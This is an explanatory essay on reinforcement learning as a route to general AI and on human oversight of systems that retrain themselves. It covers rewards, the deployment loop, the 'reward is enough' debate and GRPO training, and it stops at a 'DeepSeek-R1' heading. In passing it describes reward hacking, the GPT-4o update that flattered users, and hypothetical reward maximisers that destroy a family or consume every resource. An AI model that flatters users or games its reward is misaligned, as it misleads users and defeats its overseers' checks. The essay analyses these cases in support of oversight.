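# Reinforcement learning as a route to artificial general intelligence, and human oversight of systems that retrain themselves

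## Reinforcement learning, general intelligence and the deployment loop

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system through the results of its own actions. The system acts, receives a number that rates the outcome, and changes so that highly rated behaviour becomes more likely. *Reinforcement Learning*, a short introduction by Barto, one of the field's founders, traces the name to experimental psychology, where reinforcement is an event that makes an animal more likely to repeat the response that came before it. RL has produced programs that beat champions at Go and the video game Dota 2, and companies now use it in training chatbots.

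Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) observed in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* that many theorists regard reinforcement learning (RL) as the most promising path to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is, roughly, an AI system that matches skilled people across most cognitive tasks. Some researchers go further and hold that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence of every kind. Companies also retrain released systems on data from their use, in a cycle referred to here as the deployment loop. Software can now run much of that cycle. The question of how far RL can go is therefore connected to the question of how well people can oversee systems that retrain themselves.

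### Agent, reward and return

A smart thermostat, which Gilbert and colleagues also use as an example, has all the parts of a reinforcement learning system. The *agent* is the control program. Its *environment* is everything the program acts on or responds to, including the furnace, the rooms, the weather and the people in the house. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the indoor temperature and the time, and takes an *action*, which is to set the furnace on or off. The *policy* is the rule that chooses the action based on the observation. The agent receives a *reward*, a single number, one step later. The designer might make it high when the room is comfortable and subtract an amount for the fuel used.

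An ordinary thermostat has a policy, but its switching temperature stays where an engineer set it. The smart thermostat has a second layer of feedback, in which its program uses rewards to revise the policy.

What the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the total reward from now on, usually with later rewards counted for less. Barto gives the most common version, the discounted return:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ₊₁ + γ*r*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₃ + …

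Here *t* is the present step, each *r* is a future reward, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. The closer γ is to 1, the further ahead the agent effectively plans. Some tasks break up into *episodes*, which are attempts with a definite end, such as a game of chess. In these tasks the sum is finite even without discounting, so γ can equal 1.

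Suppose the household gets up in three hours and the thermostat acts once an hour. Heating early brings rewards of −1 (for the fuel), then 0, then 3 for a warm kitchen. Waiting brings 0, 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, heating early is worth −1 + 0.81 × 3 = 1.43 and waiting is worth 0.81, so the agent should heat. With γ = 0.5, the figures are −0.25 and 0.25, so it should wait, even though the rewards are the same. Gilbert and colleagues describe the same effect in self-driving cars. A car with too short a horizon may brake hard just before every stop sign, and one with too long a horizon may drive very slowly to save fuel or to prepare for congestion miles ahead.

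Learning this way involves what Barto calls the conflict between exploration and exploitation. An agent that always repeats its best-known action may never discover a better one. For example, a thermostat that has always lit the furnace at six has no data on lighting it at half past five. To get that data, it has to try the earlier time, which may waste energy that morning.

Credit assignment is a separate difficulty. If the kitchen is warm at seven, dozens of earlier on-off choices may have contributed, and the reward does not single any of them out. A common remedy is a *value function*, *V*, which estimates the return to expect from each state of the environment. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′ and collects reward *r*, it can compute

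*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*).

A positive result means the step went better than estimated. The agent can then make the action it just took more likely, without waiting for the final outcome. The agent has to learn these estimates from experience, so they can be badly wrong early in training.

### How this differs from predicting text

A *base model* is a language model before any RL. It learns by predicting written text. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and training raises the probability of the word that actually came next. The correct answer is always known, whereas a reward only rates the action the agent took and doesn't show which action would have been best. Barto counts this among the key differences between RL and learning from a teacher.

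Prediction can be described as a special case of RL in which predictions are the actions and accuracy is the reward, as Gilbert and colleagues do for models that learn from a stream of data. In this special case, the model's predictions don't affect what data comes next. A language model that wrongly predicts a word in a newspaper article still receives the article's real next word. In RL more generally, the agent's behaviour partly determines what it will learn from. For example, if a thermostat leaves the furnace off, the house will be colder at the next step.

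Chatbots combine the two methods. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training sequence for ChatGPT. Developers start from a base model, train it on examples of ideal responses, and then apply RL. During RL, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and an update makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Here the policy is a neural network with an enormous number of adjustable values, called *weights*, and the action is a piece of text.

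### Two definitions of general intelligence

Whether RL could lead to AGI depends on what counts as AGI, and two ideas of it are easy to confuse. The first is breadth of performance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria, reports a five-level scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that grades an agent by the range of tasks it has mastered. Level four covers most human cognitive domains, and level five covers all of them.

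The other idea is that a general system must be able to keep learning unaided. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) includes a definition that requires AGI to acquire a very wide range of skills autonomously and improve its own cognitive ability "through self-directed learning".

A system could meet the first definition but not the second. For example, a model might match skilled people at law, programming, bookkeeping and other skilled work on its release day, but have weights that never change afterward. If a new tax code comes into force, the model can read it when a user pastes it in, and may apply it well during that conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same weights as before. A junior clerk who works with the code daily will be good at it after a year, while the model won't improve until its developer trains another version.

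A model with good notes and a long enough context window might be able to learn without changing its weights. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) accept that this could in principle count as continual learning, but they leave open whether a finite context can support exploration and credit assignment.

A system can also keep learning without gaining broad skills, as a thermostat that learns continually would. *Physical AI* (2026), which is about robots and other systems that act in the physical world, warns against inferring breadth from the ability to learn, or the reverse. A wide but fixed range of skills is weak evidence that a system can adapt, and quick learning on a few similar tasks is weak evidence of breadth.

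Published definitions of AGI often combine breadth of ability with the capacity to keep learning. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper weights ten abilities at 10% each, including long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning new information. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 57% overall and zero on storage. A model with full marks on everything else and no storage would score 90%, short of the 100% required for AGI.

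*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also includes learning among the abilities an AGI should have, and lists reinforcement learning as one form of it, alongside learning by watching others. Developers can therefore use RL to build a general system, and the system may need to use RL itself afterwards. On the breadth definition, developers can finish RL training before release, and tests of a fixed model are the right evidence. On the learning definition, those tests are not enough, because they don't measure how the system changes over months of use.

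### The stages of the deployment loop

In most RL systems so far, developers train a policy, freeze it and deploy it, a pattern that Behdin and colleagues call train-then-fix. AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played with a fixed policy. A fixed policy suits Go because the rules stay the same, but tax law, software libraries and people's tastes change. A deployed system can also change the world it was trained on. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a video site whose model learns that a celebrity's face in the preview image predicts clicks. Makers of poor videos then start using celebrity faces, and the prediction becomes less accurate.

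So developers gather new data and train again. A product that stays in use repeatedly goes through seven stages, and a person has traditionally made decisions at each one.

| Stage | What happens | What a person traditionally decides |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Logs record what the released system did and how users responded | Which records are fit to learn from |
| Score | Each recorded action receives a reward | What counts as good, and how much each signal weighs |
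| Update | Training changes the weights and yields a new *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model | Which training method and settings to use |
| Test | The checkpoint runs through evaluations | Which tests matter, and what result is good enough |
| Release | The checkpoint reaches a few users, then everyone | Whether to ship it |
| Monitor | Measurements and complaints come in from real use | Whether something is wrong, and whether to go back to the old version |
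| Retrain | A new round begins | When to start, and what to change |

Google Cloud's *MLOps*, an engineering guide that deals mainly with predictive systems, describes how software can take over model training and deployment from people. In the manual version, data scientists run each step and carry the result to the next by hand, and the team releases a new model only a couple of times a year. In the automated version, a schedule, new data or a fall in performance triggers training. Software then checks the data, compares the new model with the current one and deploys the better one. If the data arrive in an unexpected format, the run halts so that the team can investigate, but if only the statistics of the data have shifted, the system retrains.

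People still make decisions in the automated version, but they make them earlier. They choose the schedule, the comparison and the threshold once, and those choices govern every later round, including those under conditions nobody anticipated. The rounds can be short. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the coding company Cursor can ship a new checkpoint as often as every five hours.

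Gilbert and colleagues observe that the loop as a whole already resembles RL, even where the model inside it learned only to predict. A company releases a model, tracks a metric such as viewing time, and adjusts the model to increase that metric. Gilbert and colleagues call this "human-driven RL". Engineers do by hand what a learning algorithm would do, and automating the loop means replacing the engineers with such an algorithm. The comparison is useful because the known weaknesses of RL also apply to the loop, above all *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. This can happen at a company that optimises viewing time even if it runs no RL algorithm.

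### Three forms of human oversight

Human oversight is people's ability to see what a system does, judge it, and stop or reverse it in time. People can exercise this oversight before each action, while the system is operating, or before the whole process begins.

Approving each action is the strictest form of human oversight. A householder would have to press a button each time before the thermostat could light the furnace. In the deployment loop, a manager would have to sign off on every new checkpoint. The work grows with the number of actions, so approval is hard to sustain once a loop speeds up.

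Under supervision with power to intervene, the system acts without asking permission while a person watches, ready to switch off the furnace or restore the previous checkpoint. One person can oversee far more activity this way, but it works only if any harm becomes visible soon enough and can be reversed.

People can also set rules in advance and let the system run within them, such as a temperature ceiling of 22 degrees or a *release gate*, which is a test that every checkpoint must pass before it reaches users. These rules work at any speed and at any hour, but they cover only the problems that the people who wrote them thought of.

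These forms usually operate together, and an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, tested all of them within a few days in April 2025. By OpenAI's account, the company approved the release because its evaluations looked good and a small trial group liked the model, although some expert testers had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The release began on a Thursday. By Sunday, staff monitoring early use could see that the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and angry impulses. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The advance rules did not help because none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI has since committed to treating such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

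Supervisors caught a problem that had passed approval, and they could repair the damage to the product because they had an earlier version to restore.

### When there is no final version

The strongest advocates of RL want agents that never stop learning. *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview hosted by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, introduces Oak Lab, a company the two researchers founded to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sutton, another of RL's founders, and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that needs constant updating. Behdin and colleagues apply this idea to deployed systems, advising developers to treat checkpoints "as evolving rather than versioned artifacts".

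Most of the oversight in the table above depends on the system having distinct versions. Testers examine a particular checkpoint, a manager approves it, and a rollback restores the one before it. If every interaction can change the weights, the system running on Tuesday may differ slightly from the one tested on Monday, and Monday's test cannot show whether those differences are harmless. People could still approve the learning process in advance, which consists of the reward, the update rule, and the limits on what the agent may do while it learns. This is harder to judge than a finished model because it requires predicting where the process will lead.

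Behdin and colleagues respond to the objection that fixed policies are safer because developers can test them exhaustively before release. They argue that a fixed policy either degrades as the world changes or needs people to step in, and that both carry risks. This is fair, and the GPT-4o episode shows that testing a fixed version can miss a great deal. Their argument is a reason not to be complacent about fixed models, but it does not explain how anyone would inspect one that keeps changing. They recommend monitoring continually and keeping a fallback policy ready in case the learner misbehaves. A fallback that people have tested and can trust is itself a saved version, so their proposal still relies partly on fixed policies.

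The choice between the two definitions of AGI therefore also affects oversight. If generality means breadth of performance, a system can stay fixed while people examine it. But if a general system must never stop learning, examining a fixed copy does not cover what it will learn next.

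## The claim that maximising reward is enough for intelligence

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) argued that one objective, collecting as much reward as possible, can account for every ability that people associate with intelligence. Its four authors, who all worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, concluded that a sufficiently powerful RL agent could amount to AGI.

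### From reward to intelligence

The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Silver and colleagues start from this definition and add that a reward can stand for a goal, so that achieving the goal means accumulating reward. The argument depends mostly on their next claim, that the natural world is too complicated for an agent to maximise reward in it without perceiving, remembering, planning and dealing with other agents. An agent that maximises its reward must therefore have these abilities, even if nobody rewarded them separately. They conjecture that agents can learn to maximise reward by trial and error.

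"Reward is enough" first gives the example of a squirrel whose reward is relief from hunger. To keep hunger down over a year, the squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and bluff so that other animals don't steal them. The second example is a kitchen robot that is rewarded for cleanliness. It needs to recognise dirty utensils, recall where clean ones belong, predict mess from conversation and encourage young children to make less of it.

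Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward matters surprisingly little. An agent that earned +1 for every round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually build a company. They hypothesise that language would emerge even in an agent rewarded only for food, if talking helped it eat, and distinguish this from the trivial claim that an agent rewarded for each grammatical sentence would learn grammar.

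The claim that maximising reward is enough for intelligence combines three claims, each of which could be false while the others are true. The first is that a reward can express any goal. The second is that maximising a reward in a rich environment requires general abilities. The third is that practical learning algorithms, with limited data and computing power, will find those abilities.

### Can a reward express any goal?

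The case for AGI doesn't strictly require that every goal can be expressed as a reward, because one sufficiently demanding goal would be enough. Silver and colleagues make this distinction in a footnote. But whether a goal can be expressed this way matters to anyone who wants an intelligent agent to pursue that goal.

Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what conditions a goal must meet for this to hold. They represent a goal as preferences between histories (records of what an agent observed and did) and between gambles over histories. They proved that a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the agent's latest experience, can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences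 satisfy five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Justice and mercy, for someone who cannot rank them at all |
| Transitivity | Preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C | Preferences that run in a circle |
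| Independence | Mixing the same third option into A and B doesn't change which is better | Maximum deliveries within an average fuel limit |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | Safety ahead of any amount of anything else |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1 | "Pick a direction and keep to it" |

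When all five hold, the value *u* of a history that starts with step *t* and continues with *h* is

*u*(*t*, then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*).

This is the discounted return again, except that the discount factor can vary from step to step.

The final row of the table comes from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which considers an agent on a grid that knows only its position and should always move in the same direction, whether up, down, left or right. No Markov reward ranks these four acceptable policies above all the others. The reason is easier to see in a smaller case, where an agent passes through two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and should press a different colour in each. Red-then-blue and blue-then-red can both be optimal only if the two buttons are equally good in each room, which makes red-then-red optimal too.

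This failure is fairly easy to repair. If the agent's observation in the second room includes the colour it pressed in the first, a reward can depend on both. More generally, Bowling and colleagues show that the first four axioms are enough if the reward can depend on the whole history, although a limited agent may be unable to remember that history or compute the reward.

Inexpressible tasks also turn up when tasks are chosen at random. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in tiny environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward that made exactly those policies optimal. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of two environments without any one reward working in both. A designer who doesn't know where an agent will operate may therefore be unable to find a single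 reward that works in every possible environment.

Extra memory does not help with goals that violate independence. Suppose a delivery van should deliver as many parcels as possible while using at most 10 litres of fuel a day on average. A fast route delivers 10 parcels and uses 14 litres, and a slow route delivers 6 and uses 10. The slow route is better because the fast one breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin flip keeps the van at the depot half the time, where it delivers nothing and uses no fuel. The fast route then averages 5 parcels and 7 litres, and the slow route averages 3 parcels and 5 litres. Both are within the limit, so the fast route is now better.

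The best policy is to take the fast route on five days in seven, chosen at random, and stay in on the others. That averages about 7 parcels and exactly 10 litres. A single reward could score driving fast and staying in equally, but then driving fast every day would score as well as the random mix. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes the general point that some constrained goals have only randomised solutions, whereas a single reward always has an optimal policy that isn't random.

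Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained goals don't always fit their notion of goals and purposes. That position is consistent, but people often set such constraints. The result also rests on assumptions about what it means to prefer one policy to another. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call the main assumption natural but "just one choice". The reward hypothesis holds for a large, precisely defined class of goals, but that class excludes some that people care about.

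### One number or several

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied to the DeepMind paper in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They argue that intelligent agents need a vector of rewards, with a separate number for each objective, rather than a scalar, which is a single number. They accept that a scalar reward could produce learning, imitation and some use of language, but argue that it handles conflicts between objectives badly.

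Suppose a self-driving car has three driving styles. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, the second scores 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, and the third scores 4 for both. A passenger might reasonably prefer the third. If the reward is a weighted average of the scores, the car will never choose that style, whatever the weights, because it always gets 4 and one of the other two always gets at least 5. A designer could fix this by setting the reward for each trip to the lower of the two scores, which is still a single number. But some objectives have no such fix. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that, except in degenerate cases, no scalar Markov reward can put one objective strictly ahead of another or maximise the lowest of several expected returns.

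Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that animals have separate drives for food, water and social contact, and that the value of each changes with circumstances, so there is no fixed exchange rate between them. This is weaker evidence against scalar reward than it seems, because a single reward function can value food more when hunger is high if the agent's state includes how hungry it is. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* rejects scalar reward for constrained goals but accepts that having many drives does not rule it out.

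Vamplew and colleagues' more practical argument is about changing priorities. A car that has learned separately how its actions affect speed, comfort and energy use can adapt almost at once when its owner decides that comfort matters more, while a car that has seen only a blended score has to learn again. They concede that an agent with a scalar reward might develop several internal objectives, as animals evolved hunger and thirst because these helped them reproduce, but they think it is easier to build the objectives in. By this point the dispute is mostly about good engineering, and much less about whether scalar reward could produce general intelligence.

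### Would maximising reward require general abilities?

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the mathematical ideal of a reward maximiser. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents it as an optimal RL agent for an unknown environment. AIXI treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how its environment works. It discards the programs that don't reproduce what it has observed and gives each remaining one a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs, which are simpler explanations, count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, allowing for its own later choices.

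Suppose only two programs fit AIXI's observations, one 10 bits long and the other 13. AIXI gives the shorter one eight times as much weight, or 8/9 of the total. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for pulling the left-hand lever and 0 for pulling the right. The longer one predicts 0 for the left and 5 for the right. The expected reward is 8/9 × 1, about 0.89, for pulling left and 1/9 × 5, about 0.56, for pulling right. If only the next reward matters, AIXI pulls left.

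No computer can run AIXI, because no general method can determine whether a program will ever finish. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) described AIXI as more a formal definition than an algorithm, but still limit-computable, meaning that a machine could keep revising its answer until it settled on the right one. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that AIXI is not limit-computable by default. They found a limit-computable version that comes within a chosen margin of the optimum, but limit computability gives no way of knowing when the answer has settled.

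AIXI is also optimal only in a weak sense. It is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other agent can do better in one environment without doing worse in another. An agent that does better than every other agent in one bizarre environment, and badly everywhere else, is also Pareto optimal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, since agents that start with knowledge of Earth would do better here.

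AIXI shows that "maximise reward in an unknown world" is a coherent description of general intelligence when computation is unlimited. We can learn little from it about feasible agents, because it never has to decide which hypotheses are worth considering. A squirrel can consider very few, and depends on eyes and instincts that evolution has already fitted to forests. Silver and colleagues also distinguish their proposal from such incomputable frameworks. Their agents have limited capacity and must act while the world keeps changing. Like Sutton and Javed, they see these limits as a reason for agents to learn, since no brain could hold in advance all the knowledge it would need to be ready for life in either the Arctic or Africa.

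That is a plausible reason why the best possible agent of limited size would need to learn. It doesn't show that a merely good agent would need every human ability. A kitchen robot that scrubs constantly might earn most of the available reward without understanding a conversation, and training might never improve it any further.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets and the family. Designers would have to impose constraints, which would come from human intelligence outside the reward. Vamplew and colleagues similarly compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent consumes all available resources to make paperclips. Both scenarios show that an agent can have general ability without behaving as its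 designer wanted. They do not show that a reward maximiser would lack intelligence, since a robot would need a good deal of intelligence to outmanoeuvre a family. Silver and colleagues do not propose a reward that would produce both general ability and the intended behaviour.

### Circularity and behaviourism

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, Roitblat argues that the hypothesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success at goals by reward, and then explain intelligence as the result of maximising reward. Roitblat compares this to a Molière character's explanation that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

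The hypothesis isn't entirely circular, because it predicts that an agent rewarded for one thing will acquire abilities that nobody rewarded. Researchers can test that in a particular case, but the general version is much harder to test because Silver and colleagues don't specify how rich an environment must be or how much experience an agent needs. A defender can therefore blame any failure on the environment or the algorithm. *Reward is Enough*, a set of McGill University course slides, suggests "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a better name, which at least makes clear that reward does nothing without an environment.

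Glukhov also charges that the paper revives behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour through histories of stimulus and reinforcement. Silver and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that an RL agent can construct and use an internal state. Glukhov answers that even B. F. Skinner, the most prominent radical behaviourist, accepted that organisms have internal states but treated them as secondary.

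Glukhov seems right about the resemblance, but it counts more against the account of natural intelligence than against the engineering proposal. Nobody has written down the squirrel's reward, so a theorist can always suppose one that fits what the squirrel did. Glukhov finds the same problem in economics. The typical innovator can expect a negligible or slightly negative reward, yet people still innovate. Adding "personal fulfilment" to the reward makes the theory fit, but doesn't explain why only some people find innovation fulfilling. An engineer, by contrast, chooses the reward in advance and can check what it produces.

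### Do practical learners find these abilities?

The clearest evidence comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its reward was zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, so no individual skill was rewarded directly. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems and struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned them together from one signal and discovered openings new to human players. In chess, the same method produced a different set of skills, including king safety.

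Roitblat replied in TechTalks that AlphaZero's designers had already done much of the work by supplying the rules, a representation of the board, a list of possible moves, a method for searching through them and the arrangement for self-play. On this view, reward can only select among the alternatives it is given, whereas a general intelligence would have to formulate its own problems. The objection fits AlphaZero well, since it could not even have attempted Monopoly. But "select" understates what AlphaZero did, because it combined the legal moves into strategies that no designer had thought of.

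AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, applied RL to mathematics and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton report in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that it began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written over many years. It then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system, which is software that checks each step of a proof. This extends the evidence to a far more open field than Go, but AlphaProof had human examples to start from and a checker that could verify its attempts exactly and with little computation.

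Both systems could practise an enormous number of times with a reliable judge of success. A kitchen robot can't practise as freely because its mistakes break real plates, and it lacks a reliable judge because whether a kitchen is clean is partly a matter of opinion. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how much experience their agents would need, and they present the move to complex environments as a conjecture.

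Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that reward carries too little information to be the main source of intelligence. He favours *self-supervised learning*, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data, as a base model does with text. A 200-move game of Go gives AlphaZero one final result to learn from, whereas a 200-word passage gives a language model a correct answer at almost every word.

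Silver and colleagues reply that prediction alone gives an agent no principle for choosing actions. Even with a perfect weather forecast, whether a farmer should plant wheat depends on what the farmer wants. They also point out that a reward-maximising agent can learn to predict its observations and use those predictions to plan. This answers the claim that such an agent would get too little information, but it concedes a good deal to LeCun, because most of the agent's knowledge may come from prediction even if reward is enough as the objective.

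The history of language models supports that division of labour. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents trained on human data achieved a breadth that the game-playing systems never had. They say RL had not moved from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards.

### The era of experience

In their 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton proposed a plan for closing that gap. They argue that imitating people cannot take AI far beyond what people already know, and that high-quality human data is running out. They therefore want agents to learn mainly from data they generate themselves, which can keep improving as the agents do. These agents would have four distinguishing features.

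- **Streams of experience.** The new agents would learn over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. A health assistant, for instance, could follow someone's sleep and exercise, and adjust its advice as long-term trends appeared.
- **Actions and observations in the world.** Agents would do more than exchange text with a user. They would operate computers, run code, read sensors and control laboratory equipment.
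- **Grounded rewards.** Rewards would come from consequences and not from an expert's advance judgement. A person who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty provides a grounded reward, while an expert who approves the recipe does not. Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement limits an agent to strategies that its judges can already appreciate.
- **Planning and reasoning from experience.** An agent would predict what its actions will do and correct itself when the predictions fail. One trained only to reproduce the reasoning of people 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and would need contact with reality to learn otherwise.

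The essay makes a weaker claim about reward than the 2021 paper. Silver and Sutton accept that a single fixed reward signal does not appear to suit a general-purpose assistant that must serve many users' goals, and they sketch a reward function that adapts to user feedback. They also count any adaptation from experience as RL, including learning within a conversation while the weights stay fixed. This makes the programme easier to defend but its success harder to attribute to reward maximisation in particular.

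Grounded rewards can make learning by trial and error slow, a difficulty that AlphaZero and AlphaProof avoided. For example, the essay suggests using carbon dioxide measurements to reward an agent that works on global warming. These measurements respond slowly and depend on much besides the agent's actions, so the agent could not make a hundred million attempts. Silver and Sutton propose that the agent plan with a learned model of the world, but its plans would then depend heavily on the model's accuracy.

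Silver has since founded a London start-up on this approach. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that the company is committed to building superintelligence through RL. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. By September it had added six cofounders, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that beat top players of the video game StarCraft II. Investors and experienced researchers evidently take the idea seriously, but AlphaStar, like AlphaZero, learned in a game with a clear winner.

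## What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

AlphaZero started with random moves, so nearly all its skill at Go came from practice and reward. A language model starts RL after learning to predict an enormous amount of human writing, including worked solutions and computer programs. If it then improves at mathematics, RL may have taught it something new, or may have made it more reliable at something it could already do occasionally. The difference matters for AGI because, if RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, what the base model learned from text limits the finished system. Agents trained this way would then be unlikely to fulfil Silver and Sutton's hope that they will go far beyond human knowledge.

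### Writing as a series of actions

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes text generation in RL terms. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next *token*, a word or part of one, and the next state is the same text with that token added. In the simplest arrangement, the model receives a reward only when it has finished, so the return is the score of the whole answer.

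A *verifiable reward* is a score from an automatic check. In mathematics, the check compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming, it runs the code against a set of tests. The score is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that verifiable rewards remove the need for human feedback.

### The policy gradient

Training should raise the model's expected reward, *J*. This is the sum, over every answer the model could write, of the answer's probability times its reward. Nobody can list every possible answer, and a bare 0 or 1 gives no hint of how to improve a wrong one. The *policy gradient* gets round both difficulties. Changing the weights changes how likely each answer is, but a given answer still earns the same reward. The direction that raises *J* fastest is therefore

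∇*J* = average over sampled answers of *R*(*y*) × ∇log π(*y*).

Here *y* is an answer, *R*(*y*) is its reward, π(*y*) is the probability that the model writes it, and ∇log π(*y*) is the direction to move the weights to make that answer more likely. The logarithm appears because the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. This turns a sum that is impossible to compute into an average that sampling can estimate. With rewards of 0 and 1, wrong answers add nothing to this average, so only correct answers move the weights.

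These estimates are noisy, so most algorithms first subtract a baseline from each reward. The baseline estimates how well the model usually does on the problem, and the difference is called the *advantage*. Subtracting the same baseline from every reward makes the updates steadier. It doesn't change their average direction, because probabilities add up to 1 and an equal push on every answer cancels out. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm, gets its baseline from a second neural network that acts as a value function.

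### Group-relative policy optimisation

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which does without the second network. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. GRPO then divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

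Suppose the model makes eight attempts at an algebra problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If seven of the eight attempts had been correct, each correct one would have gotten only about +0.38, because a correct attempt's advantage shrinks as more of the attempts are correct.

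GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. This is a crude form of credit assignment, because when a correct solution includes a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour along with everything else. The method relies on averaging over many groups, where useful steps appear more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones and pointless steps do not.

Two further terms keep the model from changing too abruptly. The first limits how far a batch of attempts can move the probability of any token. With a limit of 20%, a token that had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it gains nothing more once it reaches 0.12. The second penalises drift from a saved reference version of the model. After each update the model writes new attempts, so it keeps learning from on-policy data, meaning data from its current version. *DeepSeekMath* compared fresh attempts with attempts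 saved from the starting model, using a simpler method that trains only on correct answers. Both worked about equally well early on, but fresh attempts were clearly better later, when the model had moved away from its starting point.

### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts are wrong, the mean reward and every advantage are 0, so the rewards give the update no direction. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this a zero-advantage group in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Eight correct attempts also produce one, but then the model has little left to learn. All-wrong groups are a more serious loss because they come mostly from the hardest problems, where a new ability would be most valuable. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts will contain no success 92% of the time, and a group of 64 will contain none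 53% of the time.

*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one wrong attempt. This stops uninformative groups from diluting the update, but it doesn't help a model learn from problems it never solves.

Partial credit may make training more effective. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion weights to answer questions using a search tool. The model gave exactly the right answer about 9% of the time before training, and between 27% and 31% of the time after training with one of three rewards. In all three repetitions, the reward that counted only exact matches did worse than the two that gave credit for partly matching answers, even at producing exact matches. A plausible reason is that partial credit creates differences within groups of answers that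 would otherwise all score zero, though the study did not establish this.

### DeepSeek-R1

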